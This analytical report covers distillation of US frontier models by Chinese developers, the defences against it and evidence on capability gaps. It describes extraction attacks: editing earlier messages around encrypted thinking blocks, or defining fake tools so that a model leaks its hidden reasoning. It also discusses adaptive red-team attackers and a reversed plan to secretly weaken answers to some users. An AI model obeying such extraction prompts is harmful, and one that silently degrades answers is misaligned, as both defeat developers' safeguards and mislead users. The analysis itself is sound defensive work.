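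In November, two Republican committee chairmen suggested banning Chinese AI models from federal systems and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A ban would reduce what a Chinese company could earn from a copy of an American model, but it would not keep anyone away from the original.

American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments. Bessent's threat had the same condition. If Sokhansanj is right that distillation is rarely theft under current law, neither statement covers much distillation. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according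 to a person familiar with the discussions.

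## Does guarding the hidden reasoning work, and what does it cost?

Bans, identity checks and laws have not kept distillers away from the leading models, so developers have also tried to protect the reasoning trace, which distillers value most. This work has produced the strongest field evidence for any defence, Anthropic's report on 12 October 2026 that distillers were getting about 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude.

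### How a distiller reads an encrypted trace

A model may need its reasoning trace for the next step, so the developer can't discard the trace once the model has answered. Each time a customer's software continues a conversation with Claude, it sends back the whole conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic encrypts that reasoning into "thinking blocks", which the customer can store and return but not read.

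Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* explains the weakness, which is that Claude can still read the blocks of hidden reasoning. A distiller could send a hard problem, receive the answer and a block, then rewrite the earlier messages and send the conversation back with the block still in it. The altered conversation might lead Claude to print the reasoning as ordinary text.

OpenAI had a similar problem. The operators of the campaign that it disrupted in September extracted the protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Stronger encryption wouldn't have helped, because the server has to decrypt the reasoning for the model, and the model can then repeat it.

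### What Anthropic changed

With preserved thinking, the API checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything before the block has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API remove the block instead, but Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

The check covers only what comes before a block, so a distiller can still leave the conversation unchanged and ask for the reasoning in the next message. Anthropic therefore needs other defences.

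Anthropic also limits where a block can be used. It restricts moving reasoning from an advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards, which a distiller might more easily get to print it. On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Accounts in the same organisation are linked automatically. This makes bans more effective, because a banned distiller keeps every answer it has saved but can no longer use any blocks it hasn't yet got Claude to print.

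A two-stage classifier screens for attempts to extract reasoning, according to The Tribune. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes an earlier two-stage system against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In that system, a first check that takes little computing power uses Claude's internal activations to screen every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. The distillation classifier may work in the same way.

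Using a second stage to check only the requests flagged by the first reduces false positives and adds little cost. In a hypothetical case, if the first stage flags 2 per cent of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 4 per cent of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08 per cent. If running the second stage costs half as much as answering a request, using it on 2 per cent of traffic adds 1 per cent to the total cost. But an attacker has to fool only one of the stages. If the first catches 98 per cent of extraction attempts and the second catches 97 per cent of those it receives, together they catch about 95 per cent.

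Anthropic also now bans repeat offenders' accounts, caps their usage and charges for some blocked requests. The charges matter because a distiller can try again after being blocked. If the classifier blocks 95 per cent of attempts, a distiller needs 20 attempts per trace on average. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per request, a million traces would cost $100,000 if blocked requests were free and $2 million if they weren't.

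According to The Straits Times, Anthropic considers this protection "roughly as robust" as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons. A single leaked answer about a weapon could do great harm, whereas a single leaked trace is almost worthless, so blocking 95 per cent of attempts would be good protection against distillation but poor protection against bioweapons. However, a classifier that stops nearly all known attacks might still let a new one through at scale, because a distiller that finds one wording that reliably gets past it can use that wording for every request until Anthropic notices.

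### What fell by 90 to 99 per cent

Anthropic has described its result in three ways. In the short description of its post, it says it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 per cent. In the text, it says the amount of data harvested fell by 90 to 99 per cent. Most specifically, in a statement quoted by The Straits Times, it says the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

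The share of reasoning removed and the share of all tokens removed are different quantities. If half the tokens a distiller collected were reasoning and half were answers and code, a defence that removed 99 per cent of the reasoning and nothing else would still leave it with 50.5 per cent of its former total. The range is also wide, since a distiller left with 10 per cent of its former supply has ten times as much as one left with 1 per cent.

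A developer can count only the extraction it recognises. Extracted reasoning should be easier to recognise than distillation in general, where single requests often look harmless. The developer has both the hidden trace and the response, so it could search for passages that appear in both, even in accounts it doesn't suspect. A distiller could evade a simple search by asking the model to translate or paraphrase its reasoning.

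Let E₁ and E₂ be the true amounts extracted before and after the new defences, and D₁ and D₂ the amounts that the company detects. If it detects a share c₁ of the extraction before and c₂ after, then

E₂/E₁ = (D₂/D₁) × (c₁/c₂).

Suppose detected distillation falls by 95 per cent, but distillers have switched to methods that are harder to spot, so the share detected drops from 80 to 20 per cent. The true amount is then 20 per cent of what it was (0.05 × 4), a fall of 80 per cent. If the share detected had instead risen from 40 to 80 per cent, the real fall would be 97.5 per cent. The reported figure could therefore overstate or understate the real fall.

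An error of that size would not erase the result. Even if the detected share had fallen to a quarter of its former level, a measured fall of 90 to 99 per cent would mean a true fall of 60 to 96 per cent. A measured fall of 90 per cent would mean no improvement only if the detected share had fallen to a tenth of its former level.

The choice of period could matter as much. Distillation comes in bursts, often after a new model appears. On its busiest day, Alibaba made over four times its average number of exchanges, so comparing that day with an average one would show a fall of almost 80 per cent without any new defence. The defences were also new when Anthropic published its figure. It had enforced preserved thinking for at most six weeks, starting with accounts opened on or after 31 August, and had charged for blocked requests for less than three weeks.

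Distillers may need more than six weeks to find a way around the changes, so a later count would be better evidence that the fall will last. Anthropic calls its evidence early, and says only that preserved thinking is meant to make distillation campaigns "more difficult to execute".

All these figures are the company's own, and outsiders can't check them. If they are accurate, they are good evidence that Anthropic closed a route that distillers were using heavily. This is progress towards standard (b), that a distiller cannot get enough outputs, but the progress is limited to reasoning.

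### OpenAI's tests of its own protections

OpenAI made a similar change to its API. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that the API ties protected reasoning to the messages before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed, whereas Anthropic's returns an error by default.

OpenAI also closed a less obvious route to the hidden reasoning. When a model uses a tool, such as a search program on the customer's computer, it writes a short text telling the tool what to do. A distiller could define a fake tool that requires the model's reasoning as input and read what the model sends. Classifiers now scan that text before the customer receives it.

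OpenAI measured the effect with automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses. It used six attacker models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* ("OpenAI says others are trying to copy its models' internal reasoning"). The last two columns of the table convert OpenAI's average success rates into attempts per success, assuming every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

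| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts per success, GPT-6 | Attempts per success, GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1.9 | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 111 |

A distiller would choose the easier route, which was the first route on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and is the second route on GPT-6.2 Astra. The best available success rate therefore fell from 54.0 to 0.9 per cent, a drop of about 98 per cent, which is within the range Anthropic reported.

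The two companies measured different things, though. OpenAI knew about every attack in its test, so it didn't have to worry about undetected ones. But a test can include only the attacks its designers thought of or their software found, while Anthropic's figure comes from real distillers with money at stake. One attack could also be much more effective than the averages suggest. If five of the six attackers never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, the average would still be 0.9 per cent, but a distiller using the sixth attacker's method would need only about 19 attempts per trace.

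The test compared two models as well as two sets of safeguards, so some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI trained the newer model. OKDiario says OpenAI is also adding some of the protections to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model before and after the change would better separate the effect of the safeguards from that of training.

Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for Gemini.

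### What the exact reasoning is worth to a student

A drop in extracted tokens or successful attacks does not show that any student model became weaker. Whether a student becomes weaker depends on how much the exact reasoning adds to what the distiller can still get, and OpenAI ran an experiment on this.

One experiment trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool-use records that a customer normally sees. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests.

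OpenAI then gave both students some reinforcement learning, and most of the advantage of the exact reasoning disappeared. OKDiario reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing OpenAI allowed in testing. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. O'Shei reports that the exact reasoning led after both kinds of training, but doesn't mention that this depended on the amount of computing.

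One possible explanation is that long traces teach a student model to work through a problem at length, which helps only if it has room to do so. A company that wants its model to carry out long cyber operations would care about how it performs when it has that room. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much cyber capability a student gains.

The result fits Javaheri and colleagues' finding that a student trained on summaries can largely catch up after RL. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its hidden reasoning matters, so its report that most of the advantage disappears after RL is more convincing than the same report from a critic would be. If the same is true elsewhere, guarding the reasoning forces a distiller to do more RL and may leave the student somewhat weaker on the longest tasks, but the visible outputs remain useful for training.

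### Lost sales and broken software

Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Not all of that is lost profit, because Anthropic doesn't have to produce those tokens and can use its computers for other customers.

Preserved thinking can also cause errors for developers who build software on Claude, because many programs edit a conversation while it is under way. They have good reasons to do so. When a coding agent has worked for hours, its software may replace the oldest messages with a summary so that the conversation still fits in the context window. Other programs insert reminders or change the list of tools partway through.

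Anthropic offers replacements for the most common cases, including a service that summarises older messages and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. Both were still in beta, and developers have to check whether their cloud platform supports each one. Developers who aren't ready to switch can let the API drop the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens, which customers pay for.

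Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, handle the blocks for their users and need no changes, so the work falls on outside developers, some of whom sell competing tools. Customers do benefit, because unedited conversations let the API reuse earlier processing more often, which makes responses cheaper and faster. Tying blocks to an account also stops a leaked transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning.

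O'Shei's main objection is that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to oversee an AI agent working on its own. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that something is going wrong, and reading it may let someone stop the agent before it deletes or damages anything. The loss of oversight is a real problem, but most of it comes from hiding the reasoning in the first place. The new protections mainly affect customers who had found a way to read it anyway. A developer could restore some oversight by showing full reasoning to customers whose identity it has verified, but a distiller might then obtain the reasoning through any of those customers.

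### Honest requests blocked by mistake

Anthropic says its classifier has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent. Even at that rate, most of the requests it flags can be honest, as with the flagged accounts in the earlier example.

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 come from distillers. Its detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It then flags

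1,000 × 0.95 = 950 requests from distillers

999,000 × 0.001 = 999 honest requests.

Just over half of the flagged requests are honest. The proportion changes with the number of distillers:

| Distillers' requests per million | Distillers' requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Honest share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |

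A defence that deters distillers therefore makes its detector's mistakes in blocking honest requests harder to justify. If distillers' requests fall from 1,000 per million to 100, the company still blocks about 1,000 honest requests but catches only 95 dishonest ones. The company can't safely switch the detector off, because the distillers might come back.

The numbers are invented, and Anthropic's true false-positive rate may be well below 0.1 per cent. But customers who run agents face a higher risk per task, because one task can involve hundreds of requests. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a task with 200 requests has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

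A classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning probably makes most of its errors on certain kinds of customers. Someone who asks Claude for recipes will almost never trigger it, but it could repeatedly block a teacher who wants every step of a proof or an engineer who asks an agent to explain why it changed a file.

Charging for blocked requests adds to the problem, because a customer who pays for a refusal will be angrier than one who is refused for free. The sums are trivial for most companies. At ten cents each, the 999 honest requests in the example would cost their senders about $100 in total. The company could refund customers who appeal successfully, as long as distillers can't get refunds the same way.

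### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Customers can at least complain about a mistake they can see. In June 2026, Anthropic tried a safeguard that was hidden from customers, but gave up the secrecy within days.

Anthropic announced the safeguard in the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and protections. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective for developing frontier language models, without telling the user. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's activations (the technique Ngo and Chattopadhyay later used to corrupt a teacher's style), or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

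This safeguard was not aimed at distillation. The same passage lists distillation attempts, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as areas where users could see that Anthropic had stepped in. In those areas, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model. This safeguard and the one for distillation are easy to confuse because both protect Anthropic from competitors and give some users worse answers. Techzine seems to combine them when it describes Fable 5 as deliberately unhelpful towards apparent distillers.

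Researchers reacted angrily to the secret version. Lambert called it "appalling" and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics feared it would hamper academic research.

The small share of traffic did little to reassure them. If the affected organisations sent 0.1 per cent of all requests and the safeguard touched 0.03 per cent, it would have weakened the answers to nearly a third of their requests. Since Anthropic wouldn't say which answers it had weakened, any researcher who got a poor one could suspect that it was deliberate.

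Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, it promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic also said it chose secrecy because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, changing a request until it gets through, so the developer needs time to make it robust. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and make fewer mistakes, because attackers can't easily tell when they have avoided it. Distillers can probe Anthropic's defences against distillation in the same way, since a distiller who gets an error knows to try something else.

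The reversal is weak evidence about whether secretly weakened answers would work against distillers, because Anthropic dropped the secrecy within days and had aimed the safeguard at other work. But it shows that customers will object strongly to secret changes, even if the company expects them to affect very few requests. If a company follows the American agencies' September advice to alter answers silently, it would anger customers less by altering them only for accounts it has firmly linked to a distiller.

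## Has slowing distillation extended anyone's lead?

Developers accept these drawbacks because they hope for a longer lead. In October, Anthropic reported a 90 to 99 per cent fall in the data distillers received, but this would extend a lead only if it slowed the progress of the models they train. Several groups measure how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the leading American ones, but nearly all their measurements predate the defences of autumn 2026.

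### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model assumes that

expected score on a test = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

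Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay private. They found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Their estimate rises to six months under a stricter rule for when an open model has caught up. An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 was three months.

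A one-month change in the lead is small compared with the uncertainty in models' scores. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, which was over eight months old by then, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Averaging over several models reduces this error, but only a few open models reach the top each year.

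The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cyber skills alone. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, matches each open model with closed models that perform about as well, then compares release dates. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI's gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it narrowed while Epoch's general gap grew slightly.

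AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a broader set of tests. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although AISI found it only five months behind on short cyber tasks. CAISI (2026) later found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured Kimi K3's lag behind the US frontier on two indexes. K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The lag was less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and agentic work.

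| Follower | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | ECI | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | Broad set of tests | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | Broad set of tests | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (AISI) | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
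| Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. A lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, which nobody can measure until the follower gets there. Extrapolating from Moonshot's past progress, scaling01 estimated that the company would match Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's release, much longer than K3's backward-looking lag.

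### What else moves the gap

Some open-weight models have nothing to do with unauthorised distillation. Epoch's open group includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, while Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign, sells some of its Qwen models only through an API. The gap between open and closed models may therefore change because of what companies decide to publish.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used for the leader's model. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public got nothing comparable until Claude Fable 5 in June. Counting from February instead of June would add about three and a half months to a rival's lag. A single Chinese release can also shift the figures. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the performance gap fell from 9 to 6 per cent between May and June,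 the month GLM-5.2 came out (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)).

Followers also learn from leaders without querying their models. Epoch AI mentions researchers who gossip or change jobs, and companies that reconstruct a method from public information. Just learning that something is possible can lead a rival to put more effort into it.

Computing power is probably the largest of these influences. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, meant to separate its effect from that of distillation. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, so distillation has supposedly halved it.

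This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 16. If the leader's computing power grows at a steady rate, the expected lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio R between the two countries:

lag = 13 months × log R / log 16.

If R is 4 instead of 16, the formula gives a lag of 6.5 months, which leaves nothing for distillation to explain. The true ratio is hard to know because Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. Staff moves and more efficient training methods would also shorten the lag, but the estimate, at least as Heffernan relays it, attributes their effect to distillation.

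Anthropic makes a bolder forecast, that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both distillation and evasion of chip controls. It doesn't say how much each would contribute. Some people in Washington want such a lead so that American companies could slow down without falling behind. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked them how large the lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer.

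### The American agencies' claim about development time

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the Chinese companies' distillation campaigns that distillation is "the core" of the companies' strategy. But the size of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, which may be very different from how much the data helped. The agencies also claim that distillation significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how many months or make a comparison with a company that didn't distil.

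The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, though Anthropic released it at the end of September. Like the similar problem with GPT-5, this matters for a claim about time, because data can't speed up the development of a model that is already finished.

Distilled data makes up a small share of training tokens. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes an initial training run on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax combined, would be less than 3 per cent of that. The agencies could still be right, because data used in the last stages of training can have a much larger effect per token. But their description of distillation as "core" then depends on its effect in those stages, and they offer no test of that effect.

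They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. DeepSeek's own report says the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. By both accounts, the true cost was higher, but neither shows how much distillation saved.

The Chinese developers' published methods can't settle the question either. DeepSeek has described how it trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and Moonshot credits K3's improvement to a new architecture. But a company can describe its methods accurately and still leave out where some of its data came from. The Chinese embassy's blanket denial, reported by PC Gamer, included no training records that outsiders could check.

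### What the SCSP report adds

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* in October. The report attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. Its counts come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they aren't independent evidence. They also leave out the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba alone in September.

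The more useful part is a chart of the ECI gap between the two countries. Reading approximate values off it gives

| Date | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |

The first fall in the gap fits the accusation that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1, released in January 2025. But the gap then tripled, even though the agencies say that Moonshot was also distilling by mid-2025 and that Alibaba and MiniMax were doing so later that year. If distillation were the main influence on the gap, more distillation should have narrowed it further. The gap might have grown even more without distillation, but the chart can't show whether it would have.

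SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark data can't separate gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most discussed case. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained it on "significant" amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic separately counted 23 million Moonshot exchanges with Claude between May and July. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the model.

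K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A company can't train a model of that size from scratch in five weeks, so data from Fable could have entered only the last stages of training. But five weeks is long enough to collect examples and fine-tune on them, and Moonshot could have been using older Claude models since May.

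K3's uneven results across tasks offer another clue. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but did much worse on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never got as far as running code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable American models did so in an average of 20 cases.

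The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity queries, so a model trained mainly on its outputs would have seen few examples of such work. But K3 is also weak in areas where Fable doesn't refuse. As scaling01 points out, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot may have concentrated on coding, or it may have distilled plenty of mathematics without K3 learning to solve the hardest problems.

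Even if all the accusations are accurate, nobody outside Moonshot knows how many of the exchanges it used for training, or how well K3 would have done without them.

### GLM-5.3

Anthropic's accusation about Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is narrower and concerns cyber skills, which Zhipu allegedly sought from Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model after giving up on Fable 5. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment (The Straits Times).

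GLM-5.3 later turned out to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but this seems to be weak evidence for the accusation because its predecessor, GLM-5.2, already held that position in June. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, so Zhipu had little left to learn from Opus 4.6 on those tasks. It could have learned more about long attacks, because in AISI's simulated network GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

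GPT-5.5 would have been a much better teacher, since AISI ranks its improvement in cyber skills among the largest AISI has seen. If Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 mainly by distilling GPT-5.5, Anthropic's safeguards protected Anthropic's own outputs but may have done little to slow GLM-5.3's development. GLM-5.2 may also owe part of its ability to earlier distillation. Measuring how much distillation helped would require comparing GLM-5.3 with a version that Zhipu trained without the American data, and Zhipu hasn't published such a comparison.

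### Readings from after the autumn defences

Anthropic began enforcing preserved thinking on some accounts on 31 August. Later reports differ on the gap between US and Chinese models. On 9 October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, up from three to six.

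The nine-month figure is a forecast of what could happen if defences hold Chinese developers back further, and Tom's Hardware doesn't show the calculation behind it. The article also reports Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was already discussing GLM-5.3 on 12 October, so Zhipu had probably done most of the model's training before the new defences could have much effect.

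The article's other evidence is the Artificial Analysis index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June, Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Some of the increase in the gap, from 9 to 18 points, probably comes from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between June and November, and Tom's Hardware says that some of the new ones put Chinese models further behind. The top Chinese score also fell from 51 to 47, and it's unlikely that the best Chinese model got worse.

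The United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies that autumn. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If Chinese models do fall behind in 2027, the chip rules and the anti-distillation measures will both be plausible causes.

Distillers may also have replaced much of what they lost by switching to another model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by the technology publication The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. According to the report, they relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The report rests mainly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published records that would confirm it. If it is true, these two models can't show what happens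 to a distiller without a leading model to learn from.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December, puts China six and a half months behind. Heffernan gave the same figure in October, so both may come from the same estimate.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice with equal computing power, once with a teacher's outputs and once without. A third copy could train on outputs from a defended teacher. The difference in scores could then be converted into time:

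months gained = difference in score ÷ the developer's usual progress per month.

On the ECI, scaling01 estimates Moonshot's progress at 13.8 points a year, or 1.15 a month. If the teacher's outputs raised the final score by 3 points, that gain would equal about 2.6 months of progress at that rate.

The closest published experiment is Javaheri and colleagues' comparison of RL alone with distillation followed by RL, but it covered only mathematics and small student models. OpenAI's experiment with coding and cybersecurity compared training on exact reasoning with training on summaries, so it had no student trained without a teacher. OpenAI or Anthropic could compare RL with and without prior distillation on their own larger models, without needing anything from the Chinese companies.

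Another approach is to follow named developers before and after a defence, but the likely effect is smaller than the error in their scores. In the earlier time-to-capability example, the defence delayed a rival by at most 5.3 weeks on the easier skill. At Moonshot's usual pace, a general delay of that length would lower its score by 1.4 points. The 90 per cent interval around K3's preliminary score is 4.3 points wide, equivalent to nearly four months of progress. A single release therefore couldn't reveal such a delay, though a delay of a year would be obvious.

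Comparing developers would help separate the effect of the defences from that of the chip rules, which changed at the same time. If two companies lost similar access to chips but only one had relied on distillation, a larger slowdown at that company would suggest that the defences had contributed. But a suitable comparison would be hard to find, because Anthropic has accused so many of the leading Chinese developers of distillation.

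scaling01 tried something similar in reverse, by looking for the moment when distillation might have begun to speed up Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate, and suggests that catching up may simply be easier than leading. The ECI also gives a different picture, with Anthropic improving faster than either Moonshot or Zhipu.

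Testing could at least establish whether a company trained its model on another's outputs. IBTimes UK notes that similar wording doesn't prove this, because models can pick up the same habits from public text. A stronger test is possible for open-weight models, since anyone can compute the probability they give to a piece of text. Anthropic could take prompts it has traced to Moonshot, have the same version of Claude write a second response to each, and keep those responses private. If K3 never trained on the responses Moonshot received, it should give the received response a higher probability than the private one for about half the prompts.

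With 10,000 prompts, chance would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A result of 5,200 would be four standard deviations higher, which would be very hard to explain unless K3 had trained on those responses or on text derived from them. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because rewriting the responses before training, or doing a lot of RL afterwards, could remove the traces.

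Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have published such a test for K3 or GLM-5.3. A positive result would be much better evidence of copying than the account records that Anthropic has described but not released. It still wouldn't show how much time the copying saved. Only comparing training with and without the teacher could show that.
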